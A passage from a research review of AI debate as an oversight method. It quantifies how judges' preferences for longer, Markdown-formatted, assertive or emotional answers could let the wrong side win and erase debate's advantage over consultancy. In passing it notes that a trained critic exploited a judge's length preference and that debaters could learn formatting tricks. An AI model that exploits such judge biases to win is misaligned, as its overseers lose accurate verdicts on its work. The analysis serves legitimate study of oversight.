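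An effect larger than break-even would make debate less accurate than consultancy. For example, if arguments with some feature win 75% of comparisons against equally good arguments without it, and the wrong side always has that feature, Khan's human judges would be right in 71% of debates, seven points below consultancy.

The calculation also assumes that both sides had the feature equally in the original debates. If Khan's debaters arguing for the correct answer already had a feature at the 67% level, such as more confident wording, accuracy would be 78% with equal presentation and 63% with the feature moved to the wrong side.

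### Always misleading or misleading at random

The break-even effect assumes the worst case, in which the feature is on the wrong side in every debate. If it is on either side at random, most of the harm disappears, because it helps the correct side as often as it helps the wrong one. For Khan's human judges, a feature at the 67% level gives

0.5 × 93.8% + 0.5 × 78.0% = 85.9%

This is a loss of about 2 points instead of 10. If the feature is on the wrong side in three debates out of four, the loss is about 6 points. If the feature is on a random side, the argument with it would have to win 84% of comparisons between equally good arguments to cancel the whole ten-point gain, or 97% with Khan's model judges.

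An average over cases where a feature helps and cases where it misleads can therefore hide a large effect. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models, which score answers in place of a person during training. Each test pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one, so the correct answer has the richer style as often as the wrong one does.

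Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used this benchmark to test a reward model before and after retraining it to rely less on style, which they did by changing how much each training example counted. At first the model was right 87.6% of the time when style favoured the correct answer and 42.4% when it favoured the wrong one. Retraining lowered the first figure by 14.0 points and raised the second by 14.2. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%, even though style misled the model less often.

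#### When the more informative answer is wrong

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* shows how accuracy changes with the share of misleading cases. The judges saw an image, a question about it and two answers, and a verdict counted as correct if it matched the human annotators' choice. In one case, the question asked for the name of a park. One answer said that the image did not show the name, while the other made one up and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, said that nothing in the image gave the name.

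The researchers had GPT-4o label which answer was more informative, meaning the one that added more explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. GPT-4o did not see the image for this task, and its labels matched human labels in more than 90% of a sample. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of cases.

As a judge, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 85.3% of the time when the better answer was also the more informative one, and 26.3% when it was the less informative one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, had a smaller gap, with 79.9% and 39.3%. On the original mix of cases, GPT-4o was right 66.5% of the time. When the researchers dropped cases until informativeness misled in half of those left, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. The formula with *q* gives nearly the same figure for GPT-4o:

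0.5 × 85.3% + 0.5 × 26.3% = 55.8%

If informativeness misled in every case, accuracy would be 26.3%. The judge would be the same in all three situations, and only the share of misleading cases would differ.

Informativeness depends partly on content, so the gap is not purely an effect of presentation. Some of the gap comes from length. When the researchers padded the shorter answers with repetition until both had nearly the same number of words, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

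Reducing a bias can lower accuracy. When GPT-4o first wrote its own answer and compared both candidates with it, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the cases where informativeness misled it and fell by 4.6 on the others. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of case by 10.1 points, but overall accuracy fell by 1.4 because the other cases were twice as common. In a second method, the judge first corrected both answers against the image and merged them into one reference. This raised accuracy in both kinds of case and brought overall accuracy to 75.8%.

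### How well the assumptions hold

If truth and presentation add up in log-odds, a feature of presentation should raise a judge's log-odds of being right when it favors the correct answer by as much as it lowers them when it favors the wrong one. The two shifts were close to equal for the reward model that Wang and colleagues started from. It was right 70.6% of the time when both answers had the same style. Helpful style raised its log-odds by 1.08, and misleading style lowered them by 1.18. If the shifts had been equal, with both at 1.08, its accuracy with misleading style would have been 44.9%, and it was actually 42.4%.

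The same calculation fits older reward models less well. For the twenty that scored highest on the benchmark in 2024, it overestimates accuracy under misleading style by up to ten points. It doesn't clearly underestimate accuracy for any of them, including one that preferred plainer answers. A ceiling effect may explain part of the mismatch. The leading model judged 95.7% of the safety pairs correctly across all styles, so helpful style could barely raise its accuracy on them. The styles also differ in content, because the concise answers are summaries of the detailed ones.

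In the tests of judges that Lukassen and colleagues ran in October 2026, one result supports the assumption and one counts against it. The median accuracy of the 2026 language models was 67% without citations, 89% with a citation on the worse answer and 31% with one on the better answer. In log-odds, the rise of 1.4 and the fall of 1.5 are similar. The changes were much less equal with an emotional tone. Accuracy rose from 97% to 99% when the worse answer had the tone, a change of 1.1, and fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer had it, a change of 4.3. The emotional rewrite may have removed the difference in clarity and coherence that the judge was supposed to detect.

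Where the assumption fails in these data, misleading presentation does more harm than the model predicts, so a weaker effect than the one in the table could cancel the accuracy gain from debate.

#### Close calls and clear cases

Bias studies often compare answers of similar quality, where judges have little besides presentation to base a verdict on. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. However, tone and citations on the better answer also reversed confident verdicts.

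The logistic model allows for this in part, since the same *b* changes fewer verdicts when accuracy is high. But it treats all debates as equally hard. Suppose Khan's human judges were certain of the truth in 76% of debates and guessed in the other 24%. They would still be right 88% of the time. A misleading feature at the 67% level could affect only the guesses, so it would lower accuracy by about 4 points instead of 10. The break-even win rate would rise to 92%.

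The judges' stated confidence suggests that real debates are less divided than this. Khan and colleagues report that judges gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and that 94% of those verdicts were right. The remaining verdicts must then have been right about 77% of the time, far more often than guesses would be. Using these two groups instead of a single average raises the break-even win rate only slightly, from 67% to 69%. Difficulty could still vary widely within each group, which would raise the rate further.

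### When presentation also lowers the baseline

The break-even figures hold consultancy accuracy fixed, but a dishonest consultant can use the same wording as a dishonest debater. What decides whether debate keeps its advantage is the difference between the two losses:

new debate gain = old debate gain − (loss in debate − loss in consultancy)

In Michael's study, judges were right in about 88% of consultancies with an honest consultant and 60% of those with a dishonest one. Suppose every argument for the wrong answer has a feature that wins 65% of comparisons between equally good arguments, the break-even level, and that the feature has the same effect in log-odds under both protocols. Debate accuracy would then fall from 84% to 74%. Accuracy with dishonest consultants would fall from 60% to 45%, lowering the consultancy average from 74% to 66%. Debate would still lead by about 8 points.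 The lead disappears only when the feature wins 79% of such comparisons, an advantage of about 230 Elo points.

The result changes again if everyone uses the feature, as they might if training rewarded it. In a debate, the two sides' advantages cancel and accuracy stays at 84%. In consultancy, honest and dishonest consultants both become more convincing. Accuracy rises from 88% to 93% with honest consultants but falls from 60% to 45% with dishonest ones, so the average drops from 74% to 69%. Debate's lead over consultancy therefore grows from 10 percentage points to 15.

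When Khan and colleagues selected drafts for persuasiveness, judges became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did. The selection changed the content of the arguments as well as their style, since stronger debaters also quoted more genuine passages. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of either trend comes from presentation.

In their test of quotations with and without arguments, the arguments helped the wrong side in consultancy as well as in debate. Counting only the harm to debate would therefore overstate how much presentation can reduce debate's advantage over consultancy. Measuring the difference between the two losses requires varying presentation under both protocols, which takes many more judgments than measuring the loss in debate alone.

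## Length and formatting

### Length inside a debate

While improving their debaters, Khan and colleagues tried a method in which a second model criticised a draft argument and the debater revised it. The revised arguments won more often but were also much longer, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved or the judge preferred longer ones.

Researchers tested the effect of argument length in a tournament with six debaters. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo each entered in three versions, with targets of 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. The debaters argued over 291 reading comprehension questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judged. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with the number of words, an increase the researchers call notable.

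The break-even effect for these model judges is 172 Elo points, but it would appear as a smaller rating gap in this tournament because each pair of debaters met twice, swapping answers, and the ratings average the two results. Suppose the correct side wins 76% of debates between equally long arguments, and extra length is worth 172 points. Under the model in the previous section, the debater with longer arguments would win about 90% of debates when arguing for the correct answer and 46% when arguing for the wrong one. The average is 68%, or a rating gap of about 130 points. If the 300-word debaters led the 100-word ones by more than that, extra length on the wrong side could cancel debate's whole gain over consultancy.

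Some of the rise probably came from content, because a 300-word argument has room for more quotations than a 100-word one. The researchers believe the judge favoured longer arguments even when they were worse, but they base this on their own reading of the arguments. They did not test longer arguments that contained the same evidence as the shorter ones.

The tournament led them to limit each argument to 70 to 150 words. They asked debaters for about 100 words but allowed this range because models often missed the target, and Claude sometimes exceeded it by 70 words. They generated three candidates for each argument and, if too few fell within the range, cut the overlong ones short. With these limits, a higher rating was better evidence of a stronger argument.

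The word limits reduce the effect of length but don't remove it, since one side can still write 150 words while the other writes 70. In the main experiments, a copy of the judge model also picked the most persuasive of sixteen drafts. If the judge favours longer arguments, this step would favour longer drafts too. Both sides had the same chance to benefit, so this should have had little effect on accuracy.

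#### Human judges

Ratings from model judges may not carry over to people. Model judges rated the version of Claude 2.1 that Khan and colleagues tested well above the version of GPT-3.5 (by 139 Elo points). When the researchers showed people debates by these two models, the results were nearly the same for both.

In a pilot experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words to debates with arguments of 300 to 350. Accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across their pilots and main experiment, although the questions and debaters changed from one to the next. Tripling the length on both sides therefore seems to have made little difference. The pilot didn't test debates in which only one side wrote more.

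Liu and colleagues tested the effect of length in debates about detective stories. They lengthened one side's arguments and rebuttals but left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never answered the added material. Verdicts moved towards the longer side by 11.1 percentage points, the largest shift from any of the four alterations they tried. None of the four shifts was statistically significant on its own, but their average was 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2.

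Their measure is half the difference between how often judges choose a side when it has the alteration and how often they choose it when the opponent has it. If judges of the unaltered debates chose each side about equally often, a shift of 11.1 points corresponds to a matched-quality win rate of 61%, or 78 Elo points. If they didn't, the same shift implies a somewhat stronger effect. If the alteration favored the wrong side, an effect of this size would reach the break-even level in Rahman's and Carro's studies and cancel more than half of the gain over consultancy in Khan's and Michael's.

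That estimate probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the longer side also gave an extra reason and the researchers selected debates that had swayed a model judge.

#### When both sides have the same limit

An equal word limit stops one side from writing more than the other, but the size of the limit can still matter. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the correct answer to a question neutrally, another defended a common misconception forcefully, and a third judged. Neither side could reply to the other. The researchers raised the limit for both sides from 30 to 300 words in steps of 30.

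They measured how often the judge was wrong, giving more weight to verdicts that the judge was confident about:

confidence-weighted error = sum of confidence in wrong verdicts ÷ sum of confidence in all verdicts

For most of the models, this error was lowest at 90 to 120 words, close to the length that Khan and colleagues asked for. With longer arguments, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short arguments leave out details the judge needs, while long ones leave more room for emotional language.

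These results can't be converted to a matched-quality win rate. Both sides had the same length limit, so the experiment varied the length of the whole exchange, and the wrong side always had the more forceful tone. Because of the weighting, the error can also rise when the judge becomes more confident in its mistakes, even if no verdict changes.

### Filler and Markdown in matched pairs

Tests outside debate can hold content fixed more strictly. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 judge pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used Markdown, which produces headings, lists and bold type.

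The score for each feature is the share of verdicts for the answer that has it minus the share for the answer that doesn't. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. If ties count as half a win for each answer, it converts directly:

matched-quality win rate = (1 + score) ÷ 2

The table converts to win rates all of Soumik's scores for judges given a simple prompt. A score of 0.40, for example, is a win rate of 70%.

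| Judge | Filler: score | Win rate | Elo gap | Markdown: score | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 70% | 147 | 0.76 | 88% | 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 62% | 85 | 0.72 | 86% | 315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 44% | −42 | 0.68 | 84% | 288 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 72% | 164 | 0.40 | 70% | 147 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 48% | −14 | 0.10 | 55% | 35 |

The order of the answers doesn't explain these scores. The expanded answer came first in 34 of the 50 pairs, so Soumik recorded whether each verdict favoured the longer answer, not which position it favoured. He also repeated the Markdown pairs with the order reversed. When the two answers were identical, the judges hardly favoured either position.

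#### Filler

Llama's preference for filler is close to 73%, the break-even level for Khan's model judges. If those judges had reacted to filler as Llama did, and only the wrong side had used it, their accuracy would have fallen from 76% to about 55%, one point above the accuracy with consultancy. The break-even level in Arnesen's study is lower, at 61%, and the filler preferences of Llama and both Gemini models exceed it.

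Claude and GPT-4o slightly preferred the shorter answer, so filler on the wrong side would, if anything, help them judge correctly. With only 50 pairs, though, neither preference is clearly different from zero, and a win rate near 70% is uncertain by up to about 13 points in either direction.

To check whether judges also recognise when extra length is useful, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. The judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. All five could therefore tell when a longer answer contained more useful content, but Llama and the Gemini models also favoured answers lengthened with filler. Soumik notes that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the filler, so judges may react differently to other kinds.

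#### Markdown

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, including Claude, which did not prefer filler. For three of them, the preference was well above Khan's break-even level. If Khan's model judges had reacted to Markdown as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and only the wrong side had used it, they would have been right in about 30% of debates, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% with no arguments. If Markdown had appeared on a random side, their accuracy would have been about 63%, nine points higher than after consultancy, as long as consultants used no Markdown.

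Markdown may make an answer easier to read, which would be a reason to prefer it. To test this, two people compared 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Even if readability fully justifies the human preference, subtracting that preference in log-odds from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88% rate of choosing Markdown leaves about 85%. The human figure is only a rough guide because it comes from two annotators.

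Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference but did not remove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude's from 0.68 to 0.49. The reduced scores correspond to win rates of 80% and about 75%, still above Khan's break-even level. None of Soumik's methods consistently reduced the preference for filler across judges.

None of the debate experiments covered so far gave Markdown to only one side, so these conversions assume that judges react to it in a debate as they do when comparing two finished answers. They may react less in a debate, because it usually also gives them some evidence about which side is right. The closest test with correct and wrong answers is the benchmark Wang and colleagues used, where the richer style combined length with Markdown. The helpful and misleading shifts in their reward model correspond to a win rate of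 about 75%, which is also above Khan's break-even level.

A debater that learns to add lists and bold type could gain an advantage until its opponent does the same. Word limits wouldn't prevent this, because formatting adds few words.

### Longer answers in ordinary comparisons

Most pairs of answers differ in content as well as length. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 pairs of model answers in seven languages. An annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could call a tie on any of these. The researchers then asked twelve models to make the same comparisons, showing them each pair in both orders so that position could not favour the longer answer.

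On average, the models chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve models chose it more often than the annotators did. The difference was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In verdicts on overall quality, the gap between models and annotators was close to zero when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other, and 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

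The length limits in Khan's debates allow one argument to be about twice as long as the other, so they still permit some of the range where the difference was large. Kenton and colleagues set only a maximum, so one side could write much less than the other.

#### Comparisons that people called ties

When the annotator called a tie and the model picked a winner, the model picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, with a range from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The 68.7% resembles a win rate between answers of equal quality. If it were one, the longer answer's advantage would be 137 Elo points, enough to cancel debate's gain over consultancy in Arnesen's study but not in Khan's.

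The rate is probably too high for that use because it leaves out every comparison in which the model also saw a tie. If the model had called a tie half of the time, for example, and each tie counted as half a win, the rate would fall to about 59%. A debate judge usually has to choose a side, and these data don't show which answers the models would have chosen if they could not call a tie.

A tie on one criterion also doesn't mean the answers were equally good overall. Annotators called ties in 94.6% of safety comparisons, often between answers that differed in other ways. Truthfulness verdicts are closer to what a debate judge decides. When annotators called a tie on truthfulness but the model picked one answer as more truthful, it picked the longer one 69.4% of the time.

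Comparing the models with people gives a much smaller estimate. If the annotators' 60.2% reflects how often the longer answer is better, the models' 64.9% implies an additional preference for length of about 0.2 in log-odds, equivalent to a 55% win rate or 35 Elo points. This is below every break-even level over assigned consultancy in the previous section, but above the 53% needed to cancel debate's advantage over double consultancy in Arnesen's study. The estimate is probably too low, because people may also favour length, and subtracting their preference would then hide part of the models' bias.

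#### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Two of Soumik's judges behaved quite differently in the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred answers without filler in Soumik's tests, but in the benchmark it chose the longer answer 6.6 points more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred filler in Soumik's tests, but when the answers differed in content, as in the benchmark, it chose the longer one only 2.8 points more often than people did.

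One possible explanation is that Claude gives more weight than people do to the additional content of longer answers and recognises filler, while Gemini uses length mainly when it finds no other difference. However, the tests also differ in their languages, prompts and questions. Either way, the result of one test is a poor guide to the other. Claude would be more vulnerable to a debater who makes many weak points, and Gemini to one who repeats points.

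#### Padding when one answer is clearly better

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) describes a test that added a fixed, harmless string of text to answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other often looks more appealing. The correct verdict on each of the resulting pairs was a tie. The judges were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four releases of MiniMax M2. Verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

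The smallest model was right on only 46.3% of the original pairs, slightly worse than guessing. It may have been highly sensitive to padding because it could barely judge the answers' quality. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones also tended to change fewer verdicts when the answers swapped places. Yang and colleagues treat this as only an association, since it comes from one benchmark and two families of models.

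The 0.13 figure can't be converted to a change in accuracy because it doesn't indicate which answer was padded or which way the verdicts moved. If it is the share of verdicts that change, padding the wrong answer could lower accuracy by at most 13 points. That is less than the 22 points that Khan's model judges gained over consultancy, but more than the 9-point gain in Arnesen's study.

A small loss of this kind can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a judge is right on 85% of clear pairs and padding the wrong answer lowers this to 72%. That is a shift of about 0.8 in log-odds, so the padded answer would win 69% of comparisons between equally good answers. Debates are often less clear-cut than these pairs, so the same shift would change more verdicts.

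*AudioJudge* (2025) also found that length matters most when the answers are close. Its judges, which were models that listen to spoken answers, all preferred the longer of two answers that people had rated as equal. Such ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the preference didn't favour particular systems, so the ranking of the systems hardly changed. In a debate, one side might always give the longer answers, and then the errors wouldn't average out.

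*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested the effect of lengthening explanations that argue for a wrong answer. One model made a decision after reading explanations from others, and the researchers expanded the misleading ones from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, the effect depended on whether the question contained enough information to settle the answer. When it did, Qwen2.5 14B became much less accurate as the misleading explanations grew. Longer explanations can also include more arguments, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of wording alone.

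### Correcting win rates for length and style

Public rankings of language models also have to deal with these preferences. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each system's answers with those of a fixed reference system, originally reported how often each system won. Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version in 2024, which Soumik describes as a correction made after the judging. In simplified form, it fits a logistic regression to the verdicts:

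probability of winning = s(*θ* + *β* × *d*)

Here s is the logistic function from the previous section, *θ* is the system's strength relative to the reference, *d* is the difference in length and *β* is the strength of the judge's preference for length. The length-controlled win rate is s(*θ*), the prediction for two answers of equal length.

Chatbot Arena applies the same idea to people's votes. Visitors to its website compare answers from two anonymous models, and a regression estimates each model's strength from their votes. Style control adds separate terms to the regression for the differences in length, headings, lists and bold type, so that the ranking reflects the models' strengths after accounting for these differences.

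Such regressions predict which answer wins, so multiplying the length coefficient *β* by the difference in length *d* gives *b*, the log-odds of the matched-quality win rate. This product would have to reach 0.73 to cancel debate's gain over consultancy for Khan's human judges, so the difference in length matters as well as the coefficient. For instance, if *d* is in standard deviations and *β* is 0.2, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 55% of comparisons with equally good answers. The wrong side's answer would have to be more than three and a half standard deviations longer to cancel the gain.

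The regression can't separate voters' preference for length itself from their preference for something that came with it. If longer answers in the data also tend to be more complete, the coefficient includes the value of completeness, and the correction unfairly lowers the scores of systems that give more complete answers. If better systems also tend to write longer answers, the regression can separate the two effects only by comparing how the same system does when its answers are shorter or longer. Experiments with filler avoid this problem because their designers decide what the extra words contain.

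### When longer answers deserve to win

A judge who prefers longer answers may be reasoning well, because longer answers often contain more evidence. In debates about a hidden text, a debater with more words can quote more passages, and quotations helped Khan's model judges more than arguments did, so giving more weight to the side with more genuine quotations isn't an obvious mistake. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the more informative answer was usually the better one, and the researchers note that more informative answers are usually longer.

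This objection applies most to the results where length and content increase together. It could explain part of the rise in Khan's tournament, the 11.1-point shift in Liu's debates and much of the preference in the benchmark by Mikhailov and colleagues. It does not explain why Llama and the Gemini models preferred expansions that added no facts, or why a fixed string of padding affected the judges that Yang and colleagues tested. Nor does it apply to Markdown, which leaves the evidence unchanged.

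Length by itself may reveal little about correctness. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) studied the reasoning that models write while solving mathematics problems. In ordinary samples, longer reasoning went with more mistakes, because models write more when a problem is hard for them. For one small Qwen3 model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25. The researchers then compared pieces of reasoning that followed the same plan and differed only in how fully they spelled it out. On a set of 500 competition problems, the longer versions were on average half a percentage point less accurate.

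The released versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill were an exception. Their longer reasoning was more accurate, by about 2 points on the competition problems and by 4.6 points for one version on easier ones. Other models trained by the same recipe showed no such advantage. Restating or elaborating a step did not help in any model family. A solver's reasoning isn't an argument addressed to a judge, but the result suggests that a judge should respond to the content of additional words and ignore their number.

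The preference for longer answers is also easier to justify when writers have no reason to pad. Length can then be a useful sign that an answer is thorough, and a judge who relies on it may be right more often. But a debater who wants to win has a reason to make a weak case look thorough, which makes length less informative, while the judge's reaction to it may stay the same. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained without a word limit exploited that reaction.

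The variable that changes in the previous section's formula is *q*, the share of debates in which the feature is on the wrong side. Suppose a judge is right in 76% of debates between equally long arguments and favors longer arguments at the 70% level. If the longer side is right in four out of five debates, the judge's accuracy rises by about 6 points, to 82%. If the longer side is right in only one out of five, the same preference lowers accuracy by about 12 points, to 64%.

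An equal word limit avoids the loss but gives up the possible benefit. Khan's pilot with human judges suggests that this benefit is small, because accuracy was already high with arguments of about 100 words. It could be larger for questions whose evidence doesn't fit into a few short quotations, such as questions about a long proof or a large program. For those questions, limiting repeated or irrelevant material would be better than limiting total words, but someone would first have to decide which material is relevant, which is part of the judge's job.

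## Confidence and tone

Word limits don't stop a debater from making an argument sound more certain, because this can be done without adding words. Most of the evidence on confidence and tone comes from experiments in which people or models assess finished answers that nobody replies to.

### Human readers and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedged and assertive wording affects people's trust in a model's answer. Each of the 301 participants, all in the United States, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Some saw exam-style questions with four options, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. All three models predate 2025. Participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. On the exam questions, which few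 could have answered alone, they then chose an answer themselves.

122 participants read the explanations the models normally write. The other 179 read explanations that began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer, followed by long, short or no reasoning. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 9 words for those without reasoning.

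With all three models, participants' confidence rose from each level of wording to the next. The paper plots the averages without giving the numbers, but for every step, the data were more than 100 times as likely if the wording mattered as if it didn't. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they did not help people recognise wrong answers. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, participants had given the right answer the higher estimate 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% with no reasoning, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

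Some of the effect of hedging may have come from content rather than tone, because the model had to give reasons for doubt when it wrote a hedged explanation. One hedged explanation of a physics answer ended by endorsing a different option.

Trusting a confident answer more can be reasonable if the wording reflects the model's internal probability of being right. After reading the models' usual explanations, participants ranked right answers above wrong ones in only 59% to 60% of pairs, while the models' internal probabilities did so in 75% to 78%. UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study, described a general tendency to overestimate how accurate these models are. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the internal probability, hedged for low probabilities and assertive for high ones, participants' figure rose to between 65% and 69%. In a further experiment with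 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations at each level of confidence instead of writing new ones, and matching helped about as much.

Assertive wording was informative in these cases because it matched the model's actual confidence. A debater who has to defend the wrong answer and wants to win has no reason to match wording to confidence.

#### Why a verdict can stay the same

Matched wording helped participants see which answers to doubt, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the exam questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Their accuracy was 51% with GPT-3.5, whose own accuracy was 52%, and 45% with PaLM 2, whose own accuracy was 47%. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

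Questions with four options also make a verdict harder to change. Someone who is only 40% sure of answer A will still choose it if B, C and D each seem 20% likely. In a debate between two answers, the verdict changes only when confidence in the preferred one falls below 50%. The judge also hears two speakers, so the effect of tone depends on how much more confident one sounds than the other. Steyvers and colleagues never showed participants two competing explanations, so we can't convert their results to a win rate and compare it with the break-even levels.

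A change in the judge's confidence can matter even when the verdict stays the same. Under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who raises their confidence in an answer from 80% to 90% gains 0.17 points if the answer is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong. A very confident opening could also make the judge end the debate too soon. Ending too soon contributed to some of the mistakes in their experiment, though they didn't test whether wording was a cause.

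People can also grow more confident in a wrong answer for reasons unrelated to its wording. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and had them check its answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers after checking them, even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study, some participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear advantage overall. Hearing the opposing case, which debate always provides, may protect people from misplaced confidence.

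### Assertive and emotional answers before model judges

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, from pairs of answers that people had already compared, sampling 500 pairs for each type of bias. To test assertiveness, they had a model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) rewrite the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain. To test emotional tone, they had the model add emotion to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They intended everything else to stay the same.

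A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the rewritten answers, and the researchers dropped every pair on which it disagreed with the original human preference. This left 351 assertive pairs and 397 emotional ones. The filter removes pairs in which the rewriting changed which answer was better, but also pairs in which the new wording misled Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining pairs may therefore understate the effect, whereas Liu's selected debates may overstate it.

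The benchmark counts only the correct verdicts that become wrong, so its figures give an upper limit on the loss of accuracy and, under the log-odds model, on the matched-quality win rate. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 67.5% of the assertive pairs before the rewriting, and 35.3% of those correct verdicts then became wrong, so its accuracy could have fallen to 43.7% at worst. That would be a shift of 0.98 in log-odds, or a win rate of 73%.

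The table gives these limits for seven of the judges.

| Judge | Assertive: correct verdicts lost | Highest win rate | Emotional: correct verdicts lost | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 60% | 5.5% | 57% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 63% | 3.0% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 67% | 8.3% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 68% | 6.7% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% | 65% | 10.6% | 58% |
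| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 73% | 22.3% | 64% |
| Prometheus 7B | 68.4% | 88% | 51.4% | 80% |

Assertive wording could have reached the break-even level for Khan's model judges (73%) with only two of the seven judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Prometheus 7B, a small model trained specifically to judge answers. Both are from before 2025. The other five judges are from 2025, and their limits of 60% to 68% are below that level but around or above the 61% that would cancel debate's gain over consultancy in Arnesen's study. Emotional tone had a weaker effect than assertive wording on every judge.

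The true win rates depend on how many wrong verdicts became correct, which the researchers report only for all twelve biases together. GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts changed from correct to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to correct only 118 times, so its upper limits are probably close to the true rates. For Claude, the numbers of changes in each direction were much closer to equal. If the proportions were the same for assertive wording alone, the win rate would be about 71% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 53% for Claude. At 53%, assertive wording would cancel only debate's small accuracy gain over double consultancy.

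The researchers also found that judges with strong reasoning abilities were less easily misled. Models fine-tuned to write evaluations often did worse than general-purpose models, perhaps because this training taught them to rely on surface features. However, the benchmark can't show whether judges simply prefer confident wording or are justifiably giving less weight to hedged claims.

### Counting only the changes that wording causes

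Some of the verdicts that changed in JudgeBiasBench might have changed by chance. Lukassen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of verdicts that change when the judge receives the same prompt again, and call the remainder the excess.

Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance and emotional wording changes 20 of 100. Chance will also hit about 2 of those 20 and turn them back, leaving 18. It will change about 8 of the other 80. The experimenters see 26 changes after the rewriting and 10 after the repetition, so the excess is 16 even though the wording changed 20. In general, if wording changes a share *w* of the verdicts and chance changes a share *r*, independently of each other,

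excess = *w* × (1 − 2*r*)

The correction can understate an effect, but on average it doesn't overstate one. The researchers call an effect a bias only when the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the excess is above 5 in 100, a margin they chose to exclude effects too small to matter.

Without this correction, the effects of emotional tone in JudgeBiasBench are hard to interpret. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated prompts with similar open-ended questions, the 2026 language models changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts. The four strongest judges in the table above lost 3% to 8% of their correct verdicts to emotional wording, and most of that loss could be chance. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and prompts.

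#### Emotional tone in 2024 and 2026

Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone with 150 mathematics and science questions. Each question had a clear answer and an equally correct one that was rambling or awkward. An older model had rewritten each answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful). One angry rewrite begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and then gives a correct solution.

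The table gives the excess per 100 verdicts for each language-model judge and the change, in percentage points, in an answer's share of verdicts when it had the emotional tone.

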